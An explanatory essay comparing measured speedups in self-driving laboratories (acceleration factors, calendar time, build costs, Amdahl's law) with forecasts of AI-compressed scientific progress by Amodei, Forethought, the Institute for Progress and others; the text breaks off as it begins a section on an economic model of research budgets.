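# What Measured Speedups in Self-Driving Laboratories Imply for Forecasts of AI-Accelerated Science

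## Self-driving laboratories and the forecasts of compressed progress

A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory in which an algorithm chooses each next experiment from the results so far and machines carry it out. Most work on chemicals and materials. According to *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first one for materials research appeared less than a decade ago, and they are now common in materials science, nanoscience, chemistry and additive manufacturing (the industrial form of 3D printing). Earlier high-throughput laboratories also used robots, to run many samples through a fixed procedure. According to *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), self-driving laboratories differ mainly in how they select experiments, adapt their methods and join several instruments into one workflow.

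Self-driving laboratories often report speedups, typically reaching a goal with several times fewer experiments than another method needed, and in a few cases with about a hundred times fewer. Forecasts about the pace of science as a whole use similar numbers, such as a century of progress in a decade or twenty years of development in one. Some advocates of the laboratories move quickly from the reported speedups to these forecasts, but whether the speedups are early evidence for the forecasts depends on what each number measures.

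### One campaign, step by step

A campaign is one run of the laboratory towards one stated goal. For example, a chemist might want the brightest possible nanocrystal for a display. These nanocrystals are semiconductor particles a few nanometres across that absorb light and re-emit it as a pure colour. Brightness here means the share of absorbed photons that the crystal re-emits, so the goal is to maximise one number between 0 and 100%.

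The chemist then decides what the laboratory may vary. Say there are three adjustable conditions: the reaction temperature, the ratio of two ingredients, and the time the mixture spends in the heater. With 20 settings for each, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible recipes. These make up the search space, the set of recipes or conditions that the chemist allows the laboratory to try. Everything else stays fixed, including the ingredients, the solvent, and the instrument that measures the light, so this campaign cannot find the best crystal if making it requires a third ingredient.

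The software starts with no data, so it spreads a first batch of, say, ten recipes evenly over the search space. Pumps mix the ingredients, a heated tube grows the crystals, and a lamp and a detector measure the light. The software then fits a statistical model to the ten measurements.

The usual model assumes that similar recipes give similar brightness. The software can then use ten measurements to estimate the brightness of each of the 7,990 untried recipes, with a margin of error. The margin is narrow for recipes similar to one the machines have already made and widens as the similarity decreases.

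Bayesian optimisation uses the model's guess and its margin of error to pick the next experiment, then updates both with the result. Suppose the best crystal so far has a brightness of 62%. Recipe A is similar to it, and the model predicts 65%, give or take 2 points. Recipe B is in an unexplored region, and the model predicts 58%, give or take 10. A has the higher predicted brightness, but B could turn out much brighter or dimmer than predicted. One common rule adds the margin to the guess and picks the highest total. A scores 67 and B scores 68, so the machines make B. Another common rule calculates each recipe's average gain over 62, counting any result below 62 as zero gain. If the margins are standard deviations of a bell curve, A's average gain is about 3.1 points and B's is about 2.3, so the machines make A. Both rules are reasonable, but they can choose different experiments from the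 same data, so two laboratories with the same robots can end up with different speedups.

If the machines make recipe B and it comes out at 51%, the crystal is disappointing but the measurement is useful. The model now predicts lower values, with narrower margins, for recipes similar to B, and recipe A moves to the top of the list for the next round. This cycle of choosing, making, measuring and learning is the loop. It runs without a person until a stopping rule ends it, usually because a crystal has reached the target brightness or the money for experiments has run out.

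*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a loop of this kind that uses powders instead of liquids at the A-Lab, a joint facility of the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Robots mix powders, grind them with zirconium beads, bake them in furnaces, identify the product by x-ray diffraction and, in battery work, measure how well it conducts ions. The result of each experiment guides the next, and the loop can run overnight. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed through the laboratory's cameras. People also refine the machines and set the direction of inquiry, much as Canty and colleagues describe a self-driving laboratory working towards a goal that a human has defined.

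### The acceleration factor

To learn how much the software's choices helped, a laboratory has to know how many experiments the same search would have taken without them. It therefore runs, or simulates, a second campaign in the same search space under a reference strategy, the method against which it measures the speedup. Adesiji and colleagues find four in common use:

- choosing recipes at random;
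- working through an evenly spaced grid;
- Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the recipes evenly but with some randomness in the exact positions;
- letting a human expert choose.

Random choice is the most popular baseline. Comparison with a human expert matters most to a working chemist, because the laboratory would otherwise have relied on one, but it takes the expert's time and the result varies from expert to expert.

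The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference strategy needs to reach a target, divided by the number the loop needs:

acceleration factor = n(reference) / n(loop)

The random-choice baseline can be calculated. Suppose one in every 100 recipes in the nanocrystal search space reaches the target brightness. The probability that n random picks all miss is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at n = 69, so a random campaign has an even chance of success after 69 experiments. If the loop reaches the target in 23, the acceleration factor is 69 / 23 = 3.

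If the chemist instead wants a brightness that only one recipe in 1,000 achieves, random choice needs about 693 experiments for an even chance of finding one. If the loop needs 35, the factor is nearly 20. Only the target has changed; the robots, software and crystals are the same. Because the factor depends on the target, Adesiji and colleagues define it at a stated level of performance, and a factor quoted without its target and reference strategy is close to meaningless.

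Across the reviewed studies, the median acceleration factor was 6. This is a ratio of experiments, not hours, and it reflects how many rounds a laboratory avoids by choosing its experiments well. Sisson's report that the A-Lab iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher describes how quickly the machines complete their rounds. A laboratory could have either advantage without the other.

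### The forecasts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of compressed progress in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His forecast covers biology and medicine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, covers technology in general.

Two others concern materials and the laboratories themselves. One is on the *Self-driving labs* page, an undated introduction for the public by the Acceleration Consortium, a University of Toronto group that builds these labs. The other is from *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), where the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, asks the US government to fund more of them.

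President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy, which leads it, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

A forecast multiple is the years of ordinary progress predicted, divided by the calendar years that progress is expected to take. It makes the forecasts roughly comparable.

| Who and when | Claim | Field | Condition | End point | Forecast multiple |
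|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years" | Biology and medicine | "Powerful AI" exists; the clock starts then | Treatments in use | About 10 (5 to 20 at the extremes) |
| Forethought, March 2025 | A century of technological progress in a decade, "more likely than not" | All technology, taken together | AI matches human research effort and keeps growing | New technology, in whichever fields move fastest | 10 or more |
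| IFP, August 2025 | "compressing years of research into weeks or months" | Materials | Self-driving laboratories at scale | A material that laboratory tests confirm | No single figure; 12 if a year becomes a month |
| Acceleration Consortium, undated | An average of 20 years and $100 million cut to "as little as one year and $1 million" | Materials | Use of self-driving laboratories | A material on the market | Up to 20 in time, 100 in cost |
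| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Double the productivity and impact of research within a decade | US science and engineering | The federal programme delivers | Research output | 2 at the end of the decade, about 1.5 averaged over it |

In the last row, productivity climbs steadily and doubles only by year ten, so the decade yields 14 or 15 years' worth of ordinary progress. A forecast that the rate of progress will double by the end of a decade is therefore considerably weaker than a forecast that the decade's output will double.

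Amodei's wording allows multiples from 5 (fifty years of progress in ten) to 20 (a hundred years in five). His central figure is "at least 10x", which applies first to the rate of major discoveries, meaning new tools and techniques such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks there is perhaps one of these a year and that most other progress in biology and medicine follows from them. He is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one, yet he is open to a thousand years fitting into five to ten, a multiple of at least 100. These views are consistent if, as he pictures it, experiments impose a minimum delay that hardly grows when researchers do more work in parallel. His multiple therefore depends on the length of the window and shouldn't be applied to a single project.

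#### When the clock starts

The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast start when what he calls powerful AI arrives, not in 2024. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on a task, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to run. The forecast can't be proved wrong before such a system exists, and a campaign run with an ordinary optimiser can't confirm it.

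In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated his full definition of powerful AI and wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. He also repeated a 2024 claim that sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the regular gains in ability that come with more computing power, held for another year or two. A second-hand account of a 2026 interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, reports that he put the chance of its arrival within ten years at 90%. If he is right about the earlier dates, the compressed century would begin before 2030.

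MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade at a comparable point, when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. They think this will likely happen within two decades and could happen well within one. According to Forethought's shorter version of the paper, the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out".

Their argument from that point to a century of progress is more explicit than Amodei's. Each further advance tends to need more effort than the last, and researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another. They account for both effects and calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, close to a doubling every year, to yield a century of technology in a decade. They round this up to 1,000 and then multiply by another ten because physical experiments and equipment slow research. In their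 conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after parity, far more than the resulting 10,000-fold requirement.

The tenfold allowance for experiments is the weak point in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast. They introduce it as an assumption, and it implies that more thinking can make up for slow experiments. That may hold for a badly designed experiment, which better analysis can improve or replace. It is less obvious for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list human drug trials among the things that can't easily go faster.

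#### What counts as the finish

Amodei's list of results includes the reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease and the elimination of most cancer. These are outcomes in patients, so his forecast has to cover clinical trials and approval as well as discovery. He accepts this and expects drugs with large effects to get through both much faster than drugs do today. His June 2026 essay is more pessimistic about the regulatory system. It gives 7 to 8 years as the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe, and he expects AI to "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. At that pace, even a candidate that existed on the first day would need most of a ten-year window and would miss a five-year one. In effect, the forecast now also depends on regulatory reform, which the original wording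 did not emphasize.

Like Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast about a tenfold speedup, but their forecast does not require such an outcome. They treat progress as an average across fields, and they point out that a century's worth could arrive in a decade with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, provided that mathematics, computer science and the simulation-heavy sciences moved fast enough. Spectacular advances in mathematics with no new cancer drugs would satisfy their forecast but refute Amodei's.

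The materials forecasts differ in a similar way. The Institute for Progress gives 20 years as the average time from laboratory to deployment, but it expects self-driving laboratories to compress the research stage, the exploration of possible recipes. The Acceleration Consortium applies the compression to the whole process of bringing a material to market. Yet in its own description of the loop, software proposes candidates and machines make and test them, until after several rounds there is a material with better properties. That description doesn't include finding a manufacturer, building a plant or convincing a customer that the material will last. The consortium also compares an average (20 years, $100 million) with a best case ("as little as" one year and $1 million). A fair comparison would use averages for both, and the speedup would then be less than 20-fold, though the consortium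 gives no way to estimate how much less.

### Laboratory automation or general AI

The materials forecasts of the Acceleration Consortium and the Institute for Progress depend on laboratory automation. They are wrong if self-driving laboratories shorten materials research only slightly, so measured acceleration factors are direct evidence for or against them.

The larger forecasts, by Amodei and by MacAskill and Moorhouse, rest on the expectation that general AI systems will supply an enormous amount of research labour. Robots in laboratories are one of several ways that labour would reach the physical world. Amodei describes a virtual biologist that performs, directs and improves nearly everything biologists do, including inventing new methods, rather than a better tool for analysing data. An acceleration factor of 6 from an optimiser with three adjustable conditions is not evidence for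 or against his forecast, because the optimiser doesn't choose the question or decide what to measure, and the virtual biologist would do both. The Genesis Mission falls between the optimiser and the virtual biologist, since its plans combine AI models and federal computing with robotic laboratories.

Even so, the laboratory results matter to the general-AI forecasts. The Institute for Progress argues that AI models will produce a large number of promising candidate materials and that testing them in the real world will then be the main constraint. The same logic applies to proteins and drugs, which also have to be made and measured. Self-driving laboratories are where people have measured how much software and robots speed up that work, so their results are the closest available evidence on the experimental part of the forecasts.

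The data cover one stage of the work. In the nanocrystal campaign, the loop cut 69 experiments to 23, which saves about nine days at five experiments a day. The chemist still had to decide that a brighter crystal was worth having, choose the ingredients and build a measurement that the robots could perform. Somebody must still learn to make the crystal by the kilogram and find out whether it survives ten years in a television. If all of that takes three years, saving nine days makes little difference. If nearly the whole project consists of campaigns like this one, a factor of 3 shortens it almost threefold. The overall speedup depends on how much of the project's time the faster step originally took, a relationship computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The question for every forecast in the table is how much faster research as a whole goes when one of its steps goes several times faster.

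## What a measured speedup counts, and the time it leaves out

Amdahl's law requires the share of a project's time that a step took before it was sped up, and how many times faster that step is now. The usual measurements of self-driving laboratories give neither, because they count experiments rather than time. The closest the field has to a typical result is the median acceleration factor of 6 from Adesiji and colleagues. They reviewed 42 studies with 63 benchmarks, which compare a loop with a reference strategy, and list 33 acceleration factors, from 1.3 to 100. They started with 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, only 40% of which reported any direct attempt to measure performance. A group whose loop barely beat random choice has little reason to publish the comparison, so the typical laboratory may do worse than 6, though nobody can tell how much worse.

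A loop that needs fewer experiments than random choice can still take longer. Suppose random choice needs 60 experiments to reach a target, the loop needs 10, and each experiment takes a day. A chemist who can run all 60 at once, in the wells of a single plate, finishes in one day. The loop needs each result before it can choose the next experiment, so it takes ten days. It has an acceleration factor of 6 but takes ten times as long. A fast machine can reverse this result, because it may finish several experiments in the time a chemist needs for one.

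### The choice of reference strategy

Most of the published comparisons did not take place in a laboratory. Adesiji and colleagues label seven of the 33 factors as physical, meaning that machines ran real experiments for both the loop and the reference strategy. For another 19, researchers replayed the search on a table of old measurements, and for the other seven they searched a computer model. The median is 18 for the physical factors and 5 for the replayed ones, so simulation does not seem to explain the large speedups. But there are only seven physical factors, and three come from one group at Boston University, which also produced the review.

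The factor of 100 at the top of the range comes from a simulation. In *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022) used a laboratory called Ada to make conducting palladium films. They wanted high conductivity at a low processing temperature, which would allow the films to be made on cheap plastic. They then built a model from their measurements and searched it with both the optimiser and random choice. After 100 steps, the optimiser had covered as much of the trade-off between conductivity and temperature as random choice did in 10,000. No chemist would make 10,000 films at random, so the factor mostly reflects how badly random choice does on a demanding target. Acceleration factors also tend to rise with the number of adjustable conditions, partly for the same reason.

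The loop may also have learned from the reference experiments. The Smart Dope laboratory searched for bright doped nanocrystals by adjusting nine conditions. Its machines first made 150 crystals spread evenly over the search space, and the best re-emitted 151 photons for every 100 it absorbed (doped crystals can exceed 100%). The loop then beat that in four rounds, with 158. The 37.5 in the review's table is 150 divided by 4. However, the loop had learned from those 150 crystals before it chose anything. If they count towards its total, the loop used 154 experiments and the reference used 150, and the four extra experiments produced a somewhat brighter crystal.

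### One machine, with factors of 18 and 56

The best-documented physical comparison used a plastic part called a crossed barrel, which has two round platforms joined by hollow, twisted columns. In *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, Gongora, Xu and colleagues (2020) looked for the toughest version, the one that absorbs the most energy before it fails. They could vary the number of columns, their radius, wall thickness and angle of twist. Five 3D printers made the parts, and a robot arm carried each one to a scale and then to a machine that crushed it.

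For the reference, the machines tested a grid of 600 designs three times each, for 1,800 tests in total. The loop then ran six campaigns of 100 experiments each. In five of them, it found a tougher design than the best one identified from the grid data, which gives a speedup of 18 (1,800 / 100). In a later campaign, the team ran all the printers in parallel and checked progress every 12 hours. After the first 12 hours and 32 experiments, the loop had matched the toughness from the grid, which gives a speedup of 56 (1,800 / 32).

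The factors of 18 and 56 are for the same part, machine and grid. The 18 is based on a budget of 100 experiments that the team had fixed in advance, and the 56 is based on the number of experiments the loop needed to match the grid's result. Both factors depend just as much on the size of the grid. The team tested each design three times because prints vary. The toughness of 240 copies of one design had a standard deviation of 12.8% of the mean. With one test per design, the grid would have taken 600 experiments instead of 1,800, and the factors would have been 6 and about 19, provided that the noisier data still led to an equally good design.

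The enhancement factor is another way to score the same search. It compares the best results of the two strategies after the same number of experiments. Adesiji and colleagues give 1.2 for this study, meaning the loop found a part about 20% tougher than a random search of equal length would have found. Across the literature, this advantage peaks at 10 to 20 experiments for each adjustable condition and then shrinks, because a long enough random search also tries most of the good recipes.

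Here the speedup in number of experiments also holds for machine time, because the same printers could run both campaigns. At 32 experiments every 12 hours, the grid would take about 28 days, and the loop took half a day. Gongora and colleagues point out that time often matters more than the number of experiments, and that they ran more than 2,500 experiments to show that 32 were enough. Having to run so many may be one reason so few laboratories make the comparison.

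### People as the reference

Only two of the 33 factors compare a search method with people, and both are 1.3. One is from a simulated search by Nakayama and colleagues in which synthesis temperature was the only adjustable condition. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature, and the optimiser needed 10 once the researchers had chosen suitable settings for it. The other, from a study of battery electrolytes, compares random search with a human, so it doesn't test an optimiser.

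The 33 factors do not include a much larger comparison from *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021). Chemists and engineers played an online game in which they chose the conditions for a reaction and received results from real experiments. According to Adesiji and colleagues, 50 experts played against 50 runs of the optimiser, with up to 100 experiments each in a ten-dimensional search space. The humans' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser's average had passed theirs by the 15th. Within 50 experiments, the optimiser had found the best conditions available, which none of the experts found.

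The early human lead makes sense, since a chemist has seen similar reactions before and the optimiser starts with little or no data. The lead also means that no single acceleration factor describes the game. For a yield that the experts reach in five experiments, the factor is probably below 1. For the highest yield, it is undefined because no expert reached that yield. A chemist would do better with the software if they can run fifty experiments, but without it if they can run only five.

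### Claims counted in days and years

Press releases usually state speedups in time, which is the unit the forecasts need. One of the most repeated claims is about Fast-Cat, a self-driving laboratory at North Carolina State University that studies catalysts. It tests ligands, molecules that attach to a metal catalyst and affect which product a reaction makes and how much. NC State's *AI-Driven Lab Speeds Catalysis Research* reports that Fast-Cat provides more information in five days than conventional testing can in six months, a factor of about 36.

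The six-month figure comes from the press release and from Milad Abolhasani, who leads the work. The abstract of the scientific paper, which the university reprints below the release, describes how the laboratory maps the trade-off between yield and selectivity, but does not compare times. Other accounts have since attributed the figure to the research itself. An Axios news item, reposted by Human Progress, says Abolhasani and his colleagues reported it that February. NC State raised it to "six-plus months" on a page of its chemical engineering department.

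It is unclear what the six months of conventional testing would involve. Fast-Cat runs 60 experiments on each ligand, or 12 a day. A chemist who needs six months for the same 60 would be running one every three days. At one a day, the chemist would finish in two months, and the speedup would drop from 36 to 12. Alternatively, the six months may assume that a chemist would need far more than 60 experiments to learn as much. Part of the 36 would then be an acceleration factor, but the release includes no reference campaign that would show how large a part.

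NC State's *Speeding Up Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes an even looser comparison with the past. The university's Rainbow laboratory can run up to 1,000 experiments a day, and within one day it found quantum dots (light-emitting nanocrystals) that the university calls best in class. Abolhasani compares that day with "about seven years of academic literature". Taken literally, this is a factor of about 2,500. But the seven years are elapsed time, during which various groups also raised money, trained students, wrote papers and worked on other things, and a laboratory that starts afterwards can use their published results. The same article says self-driving laboratories in general are up to 100 times faster, without specifying a target or a reference strategy.

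Other claims use units that don't convert to days. NC State's *Researchers Hit 'Fast Forward' on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports collecting at least 10 times more data than previous techniques, but the extra measurements save time only to the extent that they give the optimiser new information. *Combined Kinetic and Computational Analysis of the Palladium-Catalyzed Formylation of Aryl Bromides* reports that using robots to take and filter samples from the reactors cut the hours a person had to be present about tenfold, though no algorithm chose the experiments. The chemist can use those hours for other work, but each reaction takes as long as before.

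In an article about Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, the writer says its robotic laboratories could make discovery tens to hundreds of times faster. Later in the version on AZoM, the writer asks whether the whole system is working faster than a human scientist and answers "Not yet".

### Twenty rounds in six months

The most useful figures on calendar time come from *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024), which reports the team's own delays. The team built SAMPLE, a system that designs and tests enzymes without human help. Robots join pieces of DNA into a gene, use it to make the protein, and heat the protein to find the temperature at which it stops working. The software then chooses the next three proteins to test. Four independent copies of the software each ran 20 rounds, choosing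 from 1,352 possible proteins, and each found enzymes that tolerated temperatures at least 12 °C higher than its starting enzymes did.

A round takes about nine hours on the team's own robots, or ten hours over two days at Strateos, a remotely operated robotic laboratory. At that pace, running continuously, 20 rounds would take one to two weeks. They took just under six months. Shipping delays caused one 2.5-month pause, and the team also lost time to system downtime, robot malfunctions and restocking. About 9% of the experiments failed, probably because of liquid-handling errors. Rapp and colleagues estimate that human researchers might need 6 to 12 months for similar experiments, and that SAMPLE could do them in two months with better planning.

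| How long SAMPLE takes | Duration | Speedup over 6–12 months by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous running | 1–2 weeks | 13 to 52 |
| With better planning (estimate) | 2 months | 3 to 6 |
| As it happened, minus the shipping pause | About 3.5 months | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| As it happened | Just under 6 months | 1 to 2 |

Nobody ran the campaign by hand, so the human figure of 6 to 12 months is a guess by the people who built the machine. Researchers working by hand would face shipping delays too, and if that figure doesn't allow for them, the last row understates SAMPLE's speedup. Either way, machine time was only about 4% of the six months (twenty rounds of nine hours, or 7.5 days), so robots twice as fast would have saved less than four days.

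The team also measured an acceleration factor by replaying searches on older enzyme data. The software's selection rules needed 26 measurements on average to find heat-tolerant enzymes, while random choice and a standard optimiser needed three to four times as many. The same paper therefore supports a speedup of 3 to 4 times in experiments, 1 to 2 times in elapsed time, and up to 52 times for an ideal machine. Luck adds to the spread, because noise in the first measurements alone made copies of the software with identical instructions diverge. One copy found heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7 and another took until round 17.

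Rapp and colleagues also concede that for some tests a laboratory could simply screen all 1,352 proteins with existing high-throughput equipment. In those cases, the loop would have saved materials by avoiding most of the experiments, but it might not have saved any time. The team puts the cost of a 20-round run at $5,200 for DNA, reagents and the remote laboratory's fee.

### Sharing out the time it takes to build

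All of the durations so far start when the machine is ready, so they leave out the time before that. Suppose a conventional campaign runs 60 experiments at one a day and takes 60 days. A loop with an acceleration factor of 6 needs 10 experiments, and at four a day it finishes in 2.5 days. The loop speedup is 24, the product of a factor of 6 from better choices of experiments and a factor of 4 from faster machines.

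Now add 300 days to build the laboratory and get it working. If the laboratory goes on to run k campaigns, each one carries 300/k days of building:

speedup per campaign = 60 / (300/k + 2.5)

The last column of the table is for a loop that runs at a tenth of its intended pace, so each campaign takes 25 days. SAMPLE was slowed by roughly the same factor, taking about 3.5 months, excluding the shipping pause, to do one to two weeks of work.

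| Campaigns (k) | Building days per campaign | Total days per campaign | Speedup | Speedup at a tenth of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 302.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 60 | 62.5 | 0.96 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 50 | 52.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 32.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 21.4 | 2.4 |

A laboratory that runs only one campaign takes five times as long as a chemist working by hand. Each campaign saves 57.5 days, and 300 / 57.5 is about 5.2, so the laboratory is ahead from the sixth campaign. It needs 120 campaigns to reach a speedup of 12, half of what the loop achieves on its own. With the slower loop, break-even moves from the sixth campaign to the ninth.

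By the same formula, at ten campaigns, an optimiser twice as good would cut the experiments from 10 to 5 but raise the speedup only from 1.8 to 1.9. Halving the building time would raise it to 3.4. Better optimisers matter most to laboratories that already run hundreds of campaigns.

The 300 days is an assumption, because figures for building time are hard to find. Adesiji and colleagues note that benchmarks often leave out the experiments used to develop the laboratory and set the bounds of the search space. They add that this work can be substantial, which is a reason to run long campaigns. Abolhasani says in the NC State release that his team spent a lot of time tuning Fast-Cat's software, and a lot more making sure its findings hold at industrial scale. According to AZoM, researchers at Argonne rehearse procedures with water or nontoxic chemicals in a separate prototyping laboratory before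 they move the machines to the real one.

Whether a laboratory has saved as much time as it took to build depends, like its speedup, on an uncertain estimate of how long the work takes a chemist. Fast-Cat's first study covered six ligands at five days each. If a chemist needs six months per ligand, Fast-Cat saves about 178 days on each and makes up for a 300-day build with the second. If a chemist needs 60 days, it saves 55 days on each and makes up for the build only with the sixth, the last in the study.

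Cost figures can also leave out the expense of building the laboratory. NC State reports a $2.9 million grant from the US Department of Energy to develop one self-driving laboratory for fuel and chemical manufacturing. The same article promises solutions for hundreds of thousands of dollars instead of hundreds of millions. Both figures can be right if several campaigns share the cost of the laboratory. With ten campaigns, each would account for $290,000 of the grant.

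Some laboratories do get this kind of reuse. *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement of five printers, robot arm, scale and crushing machine that Gongora's team used four years earlier, with cameras added. A remote laboratory such as Strateos can spread its building time over many customers. But k only counts campaigns that the machine can run without a rebuild, and the Axios item on Human Progress describes today's laboratories as "bespoke setups" for experiments that are relatively easy to automate. Rapp and colleagues consider the biochemical test the greatest barrier to using SAMPLE for a new protein function, because their robots could only read tests that produce a colour or a glow.

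Some preparation must be repeated for every campaign. *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization* describes a fully autonomous system in which the scientist can define the search space and then press "go", but it calls defining a meaningful, broad and unbiased set of parameters "arguably the most critical aspect" of a successful optimisation. Suppose this step takes five days, whether a chemist or an automated loop then runs the experiments. The conventional campaign lasts 65 days instead of 60, and the automated one 7.5 instead of 2.5. The speedup therefore falls from 24 to 8.7, as Amdahl's law predicts, even without counting the time spent building the laboratory.

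### Measuring what an experiment returns

A January 2026 preprint, *Return on Experiment*, proposes measuring speedup as the information gained divided by the resources spent, ΔI/C. ΔI is the drop in the model's uncertainty about the search space, for example how much its average margin of error on untried recipes has narrowed. C covers time, reagents, money, environmental impact and computing. In the nanocrystal campaign, the crystal at 51% brightness counts against the acceleration factor because it uses up an experiment without getting closer to the target, but it would raise the return because the model learned from it to avoid similar recipes.

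Suppose one campaign reduces the model's uncertainty by 60% in two days for $2,000, and another reduces it by 45% in five days for $500. The first achieves a larger reduction per day (30 percentage points against 9), but the second achieves a larger reduction per $1,000 (90 points against 30). A laboratory can therefore report the return on each resource separately. If it wants a single number, it has to choose weights for time and money, and the preprint recommends stating them.

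The measure depends on accurate margins of error. An overconfident model can narrow its margins without having learned much, so the proposal requires laboratories to report how well the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. It also requires them to state which costs they counted, which matters most for calendar time. The preprint's abstract does not list building the laboratory as a cost, and a group that leaves out the 300 days it spent on construction could still report an excellent return.

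## From one fast step to a whole project

Suppose a materials project takes 100 weeks, of which 50 go to campaigns that a self-driving laboratory could run and 50 to other work, such as choosing the ingredients and working out how to make the winning recipe by the kilogram. If the laboratory runs the campaigns six times faster, they take 8.3 weeks and the whole project takes 58.3, so it is 1.7 times faster. Even if the campaigns took no time, the project would still take 50 weeks, so it could be at most twice as fast.

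The same calculation works for any project. The loop share, p, is the fraction of the project's original time that went on the steps the loop replaces. The loop speedup, s, is how many times less calendar time those steps take now. If the project originally took one unit of time, the steps outside the loop still take 1 − p, and the steps inside it take p/s. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

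overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As the loop gets faster, p/s shrinks towards zero and the overall speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p), the speedup of a project whose loop takes no time.

| Loop share (p) | Loop 6 times faster | Loop 100 times faster | Loop takes no time (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9.2 | 10 |

The 6 and the 100 are the median and maximum acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues collected. They are based on numbers of experiments, so they equal loop speedups only if the laboratory would otherwise have run its experiments one at a time and at the same pace. On that generous assumption, a loop speedup of 100 rather than 6 makes the project only 7% faster when the loop share is 0.3, but more than twice as fast when it is 0.9.

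### What a tenfold speedup requires

The overall speedup can't exceed the loop speedup, because even a project made up entirely of loop steps goes only s times faster. A loop that is six times faster therefore can't make any project ten times faster. A loop that is 100 times faster can, but only if the steps it replaces took more than 90% of the project's time. That condition holds however fast the loop is, because a project that runs ten times faster takes a tenth of its original time, and the steps outside the loop must take less than that.

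Rearranging Amdahl's law gives the loop share that any overall speedup S requires:

p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s)

The table covers the forecasts from the Genesis Mission's doubling to the Acceleration Consortium's factor of 20. The column for 24 represents the loop that needed one-sixth as many experiments and used machines four times as fast.

| Overall speedup wanted | Loop 6 times faster | Loop 24 times faster | Loop 100 times faster | Loop takes no time |
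|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| 5 | 96% | 83% | 81% | 80% |
| 10 | Impossible | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| 20 | Impossible | 99% | 96% | 95% |

These shares apply if work outside the loop stays at its old pace. The materials forecasts rest on laboratory automation, so they need either shares like these or a reason to expect faster work outside the laboratory. Amodei, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, expect AI to speed up the other steps too. If the rest of the project goes r times faster, the law becomes 1 / ((1 − p)/r + p/s). If the loop originally took half the project's time and now takes none, a tenfold speedup of the whole project requires the other half to go five times faster.

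In the 100-week project, the loop makes half of the work six times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole project is then only 1.7 times faster, because the unchanged half still takes 50 weeks of the new total of 58.3. Averaging the two speedups would wrongly give 3.5.

The law comes from Amdahl (1967), who was then at IBM and wanted to know how much faster a computer would be with many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were data housekeeping, which had to run in sequence, and that share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of an ordinary one (1/0.20 is 5, and 1/0.13 is about 7.5). The paper, which contains no equations, concludes that effort on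 parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly the same amount.

Amdahl also thought that real physics problems, with their irregular boundaries and uneven materials, would run roughly three to ten times slower on a parallel machine than simplified versions would. SAMPLE, the enzyme laboratory, ran slower than intended by a similar factor. This kind of slowdown lowers s, while housekeeping sets p, and both can limit the same laboratory's overall speedup.

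### A research budget that can move

Amdahl's law doesn't account for money. If a loop becomes cheaper as well as faster, the laboratory can spend the savings on the steps that are still slow. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, includes this spending in a model of how AI affects the pace of research, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The National Bureau of Economic Research published the paper in September 2025, and it is due to appear in a book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

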